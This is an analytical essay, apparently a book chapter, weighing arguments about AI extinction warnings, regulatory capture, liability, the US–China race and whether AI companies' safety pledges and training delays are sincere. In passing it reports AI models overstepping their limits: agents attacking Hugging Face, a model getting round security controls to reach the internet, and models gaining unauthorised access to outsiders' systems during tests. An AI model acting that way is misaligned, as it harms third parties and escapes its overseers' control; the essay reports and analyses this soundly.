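The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms doesn't require AI to be weak. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set it out as a formal argument:

1. Talk of extinction risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
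2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts from the harm AI does today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the dispute is about the premises. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the effects described in the first premise may have another cause. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear, rather than the fear causing the investment. They object to the second premise because attention is not always fixed, and a richer industry could spend more on both present and future risks. They concede that some choices compete. For example, removing bias from training data makes sense if the main worry is discrimination but may do nothing to prevent extinction.

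They judge that the argument lacks empirical support. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, but readers can check their reasoning.

Their version has the critics claiming more than they need to. Calo argued only that money and attention are limited, and that the signatories had asked the world to make extinction a "priority". He could be right even if concern about present harms had grown since 2023, because it might have grown faster without the warnings. This makes his claim harder to prove or refute, and experiments on what people worry about are a better guide than logic. Even if the warnings were proven to draw some attention away from other problems, that might be justified if the danger of extinction is large. The critics therefore still need to argue that the danger is small.

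### Who should judge the danger

Of the complaints about these warnings, the one about who gets to judge AI's dangers depends least on what AI can do. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators and that most of their predictions have been wrong. But people outside the companies share the fear. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, at 10% or higher. Gebru and colleagues might answer that academics depend on the industry's money too, but the survey still gives the public a source on the danger other than the companies themselves.

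In his reply to Amodei's September essay, Karpf grants much more than Ball does, including that Amodei is sincere. Karpf also agrees that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry design its own supervision. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic because they would require every company to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He compares Anthropic's embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority held over it by METR, the evaluator Amodei named.

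Karpf overstates his case when he says Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, since Anthropic had proposed mandatory outside testing in June. But a company can sincerely support regulation and still prefer rules that place little burden on it. Karpf would rather start with existing law, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. Regulators could do that without deciding whether AI might kill everyone or relying on Anthropic's judgment of that risk.

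## The case that the warnings themselves do harm

Khan has unlikely allies among investors and officials who want AI to advance as fast as possible. They too would rather use existing law than write new rules, but they also think the warnings themselves are dangerous. They argue that if governments acted on the warnings, patients would wait longer for cures, small companies would face rules that only large ones can meet, and China would overtake the United States.

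### The cost of delay

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, popularized this view in two 2023 essays. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he predicted that AI would speed up science, medicine and economic growth. He dismissed the fear of extinction as unscientific, arguing that those who held it could not say what evidence would prove them wrong. Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

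Andreessen's best precedent is nuclear power. He considers the failure to build it on a large scale perhaps the West's worst mistake in his lifetime. Countries that feared reactors kept burning coal, and coal smoke has killed far more people than reactor accidents have. Hardly anyone blamed the people who had warned against reactors, because nobody could identify the deaths that reactors would have prevented. If warnings about AI delayed a drug by five years, the patients who died because of the delay would be just as hard to identify.

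A rough calculation shows how much a pause in AI development must reduce the risk of extinction to save more lives than it loses. About 60 million people die each year, and about 8 billion are alive. Suppose AI will eventually prevent a fifth of all deaths, and a pause postpones this by one year. The pause then leads to 12 million deaths that AI would have prevented. Counting only people alive today, it still saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.15 percentage points (12 million divided by 8 billion). Even if AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be only 0.75 points.

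Somebody who puts the risk of extinction at 5% can accept everything Andreessen says about medicine and still favour a year's delay, if the year removes at least 3% of that risk. Andreessen would reject the 5%. He and the campaigners really disagree about how large the danger is, and the lives that AI might save do not settle that. His argument is much stronger against a delay with no plan for reducing the risk, since it would hold back treatments that could save lives without making anyone safer.

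The nuclear precedent is also a poor match for the past four years. Fear of reactors stopped many countries from building them, whereas no company paused after the 2023 letter, and the halts of 2026 lasted weeks. The warnings may do harm later, but they have not yet delayed AI enough to cause many deaths.

### Rules that favour the largest companies

Andreessen also argued that sincere warnings could end up serving big business. He compared the debate to Prohibition, when Baptists wanted to ban alcohol on moral grounds and bootleggers made money from the ban. In AI, he wrote, the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from rules that keep out start-ups and free software.

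In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and predicted that if their fear-mongering succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI". Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review the same month that some large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they did not want to compete with open source. Meta had an interest too, since it was giving away the weights of its own models.

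Rules can favour large companies because compliance often costs about the same whatever a company's size. A $5 million audit would cost half the annual revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million, but only 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion. A law that required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model would in effect ban the open release of model weights, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. LeCun and Ng opposed SB 1047, a Californian safety bill of 2024. Its supporters narrowed the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled, but the governor vetoed the bill.

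Most of these proposals exempt small developers. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The law that California passed in 2025 applies its strictest requirements to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's plan of June 2026 would require tests only above a set amount of computation, and the licences Altman proposed were for the most capable models. But many start-ups build their products on a large company's open-weight model, and an exemption for small developers does not help them if the large company stops releasing it.

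The dispute resumed in July 2026, when 235 companies signed the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Microsoft led the effort, and Nvidia and Amazon signed. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) interprets the letter as an attempt to stop the American government from banning or limiting open-weight models. The letter argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". OpenAI signed later, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the leading companies spread fear to get rid of open competitors.

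Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days later it replied that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", but warned that people could misuse AI models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. It also wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains a model on huge numbers of another model's answers. The letter had defended distillation as a normal technique.

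The signatories are right that independent researchers can test an open-weight model far more thoroughly than a closed one. But a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model, as it could a closed one, if the model turns out to help people make weapons. The signatories' objection is therefore strong against rules for all models, but much weaker against a compulsory test for the few most capable.

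### The lead over China

Andreessen wrote in 2023 that the greatest risk of AI was that China would come to dominate it. David Sacks, a technology investor who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, titled *Winning the Race*. People who make this argument expect AI to decide which country is strongest militarily and economically. They argue that if only American companies slow down, China will still build the dangerous technology, under a government that tolerates less criticism and has fewer checks on its power.

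This is a strong argument against a long halt by the United States alone, but a weaker one against a slowdown shorter than the American lead, which is the limit Amodei accepted. It also assumes that China's leaders would race no matter what the United States did.

Chinese officials have often spoken as if they share the fear. In November 2023 China, the United States and other governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, said at Davos that nobody can press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

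The statements make an agreement more plausible than Trump and Sacks suggest, but they don't prove that China would slow down. A government can call for restraint while its companies keep building, and China would benefit if its rivals took such warnings more seriously than it did. Negotiators could test China's sincerity by asking it to accept inspections.

### Trump, Huang and the charge of conspiracy

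On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump answered him and the other technology leaders who had endorsed the idea. He called the claim that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity "a HOAX" and wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he added that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

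Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". This fits badly with the view of his allies Sacks and Andreessen, who think the leaders want regulation because it would protect them. Trump also boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. ABC News notes that the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. If the government imposed the ban for safety reasons, it had already accepted that a model can be too dangerous to leave to its developer's judgment.

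The same day, Trump called Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speaker. Trump said that "the robots will not be taking over" and that the campaign against AI might come from "political people" or from China. Huang agreed that the president had seen through the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026).

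Huang was less dismissive when he spoke for himself. *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Huang called predictions of the end of the world "not grounded in science" but praised Jacob Coxon's "great courage" in raising his concerns. Huang thought the panic had created a false choice between speed and safety. He also advised any AI company that felt it was losing control to slow down or stop for a while. That advice is sensible for a company that knows it is in trouble, but Benton and Coxon worried more about companies that notice too late or feel unable to stop while their rivals continue.

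A few days earlier, Huang had suggested that security companies benefit from alarm about AI and hacking. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem," he said. One can question his motives in the same way, because Nvidia sells chips that AI companies would buy more slowly in a slowdown. Its shares fell 3.4% on the day of Trump's call.

Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, made a more detailed version of the charge in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He says Coxon had links to effective altruism before joining an AI company. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members fear that AI could cause human extinction. According to Goertzel, Coxon was a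 fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics, and received $20,159 in 2022 from a foundation that supports the movement. Goertzel admits that the exact sum is "online gossip at this point".

"This is not a marketing stunt," Coxon wrote, and Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. The evidence, if accurate, suggests that Coxon was already worried about AI when he took the job, which matters to anyone who thought his work at the companies had first alarmed him. It does not show that anybody else planned his resignation. The two accusers also disagree. Goertzel blames a network of activists, while Sacks portrayed the panic as a ploy by the big companies, two of which Coxon had publicly accused of gambling with people's lives.

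In the autumn Trump stopped dismissing the danger outright, though he still opposed strong rules. In October he announced a federal task force on superintelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

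### Sacks's answer to Amodei

Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, answered Amodei and Altman more carefully than Trump did. He told their companies to slow down if they thought it necessary and to stop asking for anything in return. If they wanted to avoid superintelligence, he wrote, they could simply agree among themselves not to create it. He told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop seeking an approval process to replace product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

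Sacks repeated the refusal in a Bloomberg interview on 14 September. He said that making a safe product was a company's basic duty and that it felt as if the companies were bargaining with the government over it. But he was willing to accept some regulation. 凤凰网's Chinese account of the interview, *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), reports that he supported transparency standards and called audits a good idea if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. He doubted that METR, the evaluator Amodei had named, was independent in this way.

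The administration kept to this position when AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. It called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Alvaro Bedoya, a former Federal Trade Commissioner, also thought the companies were using an exaggerated threat to justify a "cartel of billionaire AI companies".

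One weakness in Sacks's advice is that antitrust law may forbid companies from agreeing not to build something. Stan reports that the consumers who sued over the alleged slowdown agreement cite both Amodei's request for a waiver and Altman's reply. Each company could legally slow down alone, but it would risk losing ground to the others.

Sacks and Amodei agree more than their language suggests. Both want transparency and outside auditors, and Amodei's November plan would leave companies liable for harm they caused through carelessness. They mainly disagree about whether competitors may agree on a pace, and whether a government should be able to stop a dangerous model before it hurts anyone.

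### Whether liability is enough

Product liability lets people harmed by a defective product make the manufacturer pay. Its supporters say this rewards safety without requiring officials to understand the technology. A company that expects to pay for accidents will prevent them whenever prevention is cheaper, and it usually knows better than a regulator how to do so. Liability also doesn't require a licensing agency, which large companies could capture.

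Lina Khan agrees with Sacks that the government already has the power it needs to act. On 13 September she wrote that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books", and that law enforcers can charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous products. Wright (2026) explains in *A Reminder From Lina Khan* that she also relied on *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.*, a 1934 Supreme Court decision. Keppel had hidden coins in some of its penny sweets, which tempted children to gamble. Competitors who disapproved lost business unless they did the same, and the court held that the Federal Trade Commission could stop the practice as unfair competition.

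Khan's argument fits the AI race well, since companies say rivals force them to move faster than they would like. It would also let the commission act before an accident, which an ordinary lawsuit usually cannot do. But the commission would have to show which practices were unfairly dangerous, which would require something like the safety standards that Sacks does not want the government to impose through an approval process.

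Ordinary liability works best when the harm is limited and the victim can identify the company responsible, as in OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. It works badly for a catastrophe, because no company can pay more than it owns, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so society should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the risk. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose at most that amount, so its own expected loss is $10 billion, and liability gives it no reason to spend more.

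Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a way to narrow this gap. When an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a disaster, he wants courts to add punitive damages that reflect the possible disaster. Companies would then pay for some of the risk while they still could. The proposal would help only if a smaller accident came first and a court could estimate how much worse it might have been.

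Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, rejects the choice between liability and regulation. At a Senate hearing in 2023, he said that lawsuits could take a decade or more. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026), he points out that commercial aviation has both liability and safety rules. Senator Josh Hawley had asked at the 2023 hearing, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" By 2026, Hawley supported both liability and regulation.

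The European Union is also combining liability with regulation, by adding a new liability law while keeping its separate AI Act. From 9 December 2026, software will count as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will have to prove that the software was defective but not that its maker was careless. The liability law compensates only individuals, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use it after an attack.

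Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that American senators from both parties want to go further and impose civil and criminal liability on the makers and users of advanced models. The threat of prison could deter an executive whose company could never pay for the damage. But prosecutors would have to be willing to bring such cases, and Marcus complains that the Trump administration has done nothing about OpenAI's security incidents under existing law.

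## Whether the companies meant what they said

Richard Seymour thinks AI insiders talk of extinction to sell their products, and David Sacks thinks their companies want rules that keep competitors out. *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator, accused Dario Amodei of taking an "alarmist approach" to AI just before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Amodei had written in September that Anthropic's warnings got it "accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture".

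These accusations combine three questions: whether the executives believe their warnings, whether the warnings serve them, and whether the warnings are true. Only evidence about AI can show how dangerous it is. Warnings can clearly serve a company. Quartz called the timing of Amodei's January essay on catastrophe "marketing-grade" because Anthropic updated its chatbot the same day, but allowed that the argument might be sincere. It is harder to judge whether executives believe their warnings, and the best evidence is what their companies did.

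### When a statement is evidence of belief

A statement is the best evidence of a speaker's beliefs when it requires a sacrifice that an insincere speaker would not make. The economist Michael Spence made this idea famous in 1973 with the example of education. A degree can show employers that a worker is able if less able people would find it too hard to get.

Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that a company sincerely fears its own technology. Warnings are easy to issue, so perhaps 90% of sincere companies and 60% of insincere ones would issue one. Hearing a warning should then raise the chance that the company is sincere from 50% to only 60%. Now suppose the company instead gives up a large contract for the sake of safety, which 30% of sincere companies would do but only 3% of insincere ones. That should raise the chance from 50% to about 91%. The numbers are invented, but in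 general an action is stronger evidence of sincerity when sincere companies are many times more likely than insincere ones to take it.

The test works less well in reverse. A company that keeps building AI may be insincere, or it may believe, as Amodei does, that stopping alone would let somebody worse take the lead. Its attitude to rules that would also bind its competitors is better evidence of its sincerity, because under such rules it could slow down without falling behind.

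### What the companies asked lawmakers for

OpenAI resisted the first major rules of this kind. In 2023 Billy Perrigo of *Time* obtained documents showing that it had lobbied the European Union to weaken the planned AI Act. In September 2022 OpenAI had told European officials that GPT-3, one of its language models, was not by itself "a high-risk system". It wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that used such models for risky purposes. In May 2023, the same month he asked the US Senate to require licences for AI, Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the remark within days.

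The two positions do not quite contradict each other, since Altman wanted licences only for models more capable than GPT-3. But OpenAI asked for strict rules in Washington, where a licensing law was a distant prospect, and resisted them in Europe, where rules were close to adoption and would soon impose costs on it.

California's 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047, would have applied to nearly all of OpenAI's American rivals. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that it would slow innovation and that such rules should be left to the federal government. Two former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was proposed. OpenAI's preference for federal rules would be more convincing if it had then pressed for strict ones. Instead, in March 2025, it asked the White House to override state AI laws in return for AI companies'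 voluntary cooperation.

Anthropic first asked lawmakers to weaken SB 1047, partly by removing the state's power to sue a company before any harm had happened. After they made many of the changes it wanted, Anthropic gave the bill lukewarm support, writing to the governor that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Anthropic also supported SB 53, California's disclosure law of 2025. Amodei says the company did so when AI regulation was very unpopular, and that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

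Amodei said this in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode (formerly Encode Justice), which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin had criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress and that was leaked in October 2026. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, made it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. A month later he wrote that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. The criticism may have changed his mind, but Anthropic had asked for the terms in the draft when it did not expect the public to read them.

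### Political money

The AI industry funded both opponents and supporters of AI regulation in the 2026 American elections. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them. Its backers included Marc Andreessen's investment firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to a rival network, Public First, which supports AI regulation.

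*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed the two networks' spending for The Intercept. According to a summary, Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), they spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who had written an AI bill in New York's legislature. Bores lost, but said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

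By autumn, the AI super PACs faced a backlash from voters of both parties, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans they backed lost.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Brockman and Altman published an essay on 30 November proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. The money Brockman gave to a campaign against state rules is better evidence of what he wanted at the time than a later essay, though he may have changed his mind, and one executive's donations are not company policy. Anthropic's donation fits its public position but cost it little. *Anthropic研究员辞职，警告AI竞赛正“拿全人类的命下注”* (Huxiu, 2026) reports that the company raised $30 billion from investors that same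 month. The donation was about 0.07% of that amount.

### Telling capture from sincere support

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might achieve regulatory capture. The table shows the channels of influence the experts named most often.

| Channel | How it works | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
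| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research, for instance by paying for it | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' respect for prestigious companies | 7 |
| Media capture | Shaping news coverage | 7 |

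The experts mainly feared that companies would get no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favour some goals over others. Andreessen had nearly the opposite worry, that strict rules would be ones only large companies could afford to follow. Interviews can't show how often capture happens, but these help explain how it can happen even when executives are sincere. An executive who truly fears extinction may spend a whole meeting with a senator discussing that risk and leave no time for copyright or lost jobs.

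A good rule may help a careful company, so a more useful test is whether the company also supports the parts of the rule that hurt it. A company seeking favours would want compliance with the law to protect it from lawsuits, and would want to choose its own inspectors. Amodei has rejected that legal protection. Anthropic's record on inspectors is weaker, since it chose METR as an evaluator and, according to the critic SE Gyges, can revoke METR's authority. Another warning sign is a company asking for softer rules in private than in public. OpenAI's European papers and Anthropic's leaked draft are therefore better evidence of regulatory capture than anything in their executives' essays.

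### Pledges and their price

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on aligning superintelligence, to be used over four years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. By then both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI gained good publicity from the pledge and gave up little. The pledge set no amount for any year, and OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had, so outsiders could not measure the shortfall.

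Anthropic's pledge was more precise. In 2023 it promised not to train or release models that crossed certain danger thresholds until it had suitable safeguards. Such a promise gets harder to keep as models become more dangerous. Anthropic withdrew the unconditional version in February 2026, when it was becoming harder to keep. Huxiu reports that under the new policy Anthropic will be at least as safe as its main competitors, but may slow down only if it is in the lead and judges the risk of catastrophe to be significant. Anthropic's reason was that its rivals would not stop, but that reason was just as good in 2023. To its credit, Anthropic changed the policy openly instead of quietly reinterpreting the thresholds.

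In the same month Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled it a national security risk. A district court called the government's actions retaliation in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company expects the dispute may lead customers to delay or abandon purchases. A company that only pretended to have principles would probably have signed, so the refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic will accept harm to its business to prevent some uses of AI. It has little bearing on whether the company fears extinction.

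Beyond the draft bill, Calvin criticized Anthropic's $500 billion in deals for computing power, its large internal spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the withdrawn pledge. Amodei answered by listing commercially costly choices, including strict filters against biological weapons, the delayed release of Claude Mythos, the refusal to sell to companies based in China, and the Pentagon dispute. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive but thinks Anthropic had to make several of them for other reasons.

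Much of Calvin's list does not help to settle whether Anthropic is sincere, because a company that honestly believed it had to stay in the lead would also buy computing power and automate its research. A letter that Anthropic sent to Congress is harder to excuse, because staying in the lead does not require a company to play down its own accidents. In the letter, Anthropic attributed its models' hacking of outsiders to a "misconfiguration" and not to misaligned goals, an explanation it later backed away from.

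### What employees risked

Employees can risk their own money and careers to give a warning. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to the shares, and OpenAI released former staff from the agreements.

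A month later Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". Eleven of the thirteen had worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. According to Digital Trends' *AI researchers warn of ‘human extinction’ threat without further oversight*, they argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and know much about their systems' dangers that governments do not. They asked the companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous way for employees to reach boards and regulators, and not to punish employees who went public if that failed.

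Companies in other industries use such agreements too, so OpenAI's do not prove that it was hiding a danger. But they make former employees' silence harder to interpret, because those who don't complain may be satisfied or may have signed an agreement.

After Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, two senior researchers still at Anthropic confirmed part of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Nolan reports that he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He considered the risk from its existing models low. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said researchers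 had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Hubinger risked little by saying that AI might kill everyone, because Amodei had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. Admitting that the company had no plan was riskier, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and few sellers would tell investors that a product's makers do not know how to control its successors. Marks's remark also counts against the idea that executives spread a fear they do not share, although he could judge his superiors' beliefs only from what they said and did around him.

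### The stock market listings

If Anthropic warned of catastrophe mainly to impress investors, the obvious place to do so was its prospectus, which became public on 26 October 2026. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the prospectus also discloses that four of the company's models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during security tests. Like other companies' risk disclosures, these warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic believes. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the prospectus plays the danger down, because it mentions extinction only briefly and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. That reading fits badly with Moreno's suspicion that the company was raising the alarm to prepare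 for its listing.

Mowshowitz's other conclusion is more awkward for Anthropic. He reads the prospectus as a plan for recursive self-improvement, and as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A month earlier, Amodei had called for slower progress, partly because AI was helping to build its successors. These positions are compatible if Anthropic wants limits on all companies and intends to race until they exist, but investors are funding its effort to win that race.

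OpenAI gave safety as a reason not to go public in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that a listing would come at an "ill-advised moment". Three days before that report, Nolan had written that OpenAI's timetable was already slipping towards 2027. If the company was going to wait anyway, citing safety did not require it to change its plans.

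### The training halts and the November delay

OpenAI's two-week halt in August followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Lotz reports that the company also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got round security controls to reach the internet. Both decisions slowed its work, but they are better evidence of ordinary prudence than of a fear of extinction. Almost any company whose product had broken into somebody else's computers would want to find out why before continuing, if only to avoid being sued.

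Anthropic's decision to delay its next model had no such trigger, according to Amodei. On 30 November he announced that pretraining would start in January instead of November. He wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

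Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a full six-week setback would use up nearly half of it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, modeled the six-week delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

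Anthropic's six-week delay might postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because it delayed one training run and not its research. Its staff can keep looking for better methods until January, so the model they train then should be better than the one they would have trained in November. Their main permanent loss is probably the help the earlier model would have given them with later research. The possible six-week delay in selling a new product is relevant to whether Anthropic will accept commercial losses for safety, but the two to three days are the relevant figure for how much the delay improved safety.

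It is also unclear how much Anthropic gave up. Commenting on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the weeks refining them anyway, in which case it gave up nothing by making the announcement. Another reader replied that somebody inside would expose such a trick. Evaluators working in Anthropic's offices could also check whether the company had planned to start in November.

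Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to alignment and related work. A change in staffing is harder to dismiss as insincere, because researchers are scarce and the employees would know if the move were a pretence.

Amodei announced the delay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, in a listing that raised $81 billion. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have contributed, and Amodei could not have counted on the rise, but investors evidently did not regard the delay as a serious loss. Announcing it before the sale would have been stronger evidence of sincerity, because a fall in the price would then have cost the company money.

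METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff that the company was also improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, at that rate Anthropic would make about as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it would have made in 92 weeks at its earlier pace.

On the same day, Amodei made a smaller promise that may have more effect. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's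 model to estimate a 37-day delay to superintelligence. But Anthropic has adopted the rule only as an experiment.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the offer absurdly small. He compares Anthropic to a driver who knows that the Grand Canyon is somewhere ahead in thick fog, and slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that only stopping would be safe. The comparison assumes a cliff that nobody can see in time, which Amodei would dispute. But a delay of 37 days falls far short of the extra year or two that Amodei himself hopes to gain.

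January will be a harder test. Anthropic has said it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safeguards by then, and each extra week will set it back more if its competitors have begun training stronger models.

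## How concern spread through the news and the public

Most people who heard these warnings got them from the news, and most news about AI's dangers was about dangers other than extinction. American opinion turned sharply against AI between December 2022 and August 2023, when the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared. But ChatGPT was also spreading fast in those months, and the warnings of autumn 2026 have had a less visible effect on the polls.

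### What the press reported

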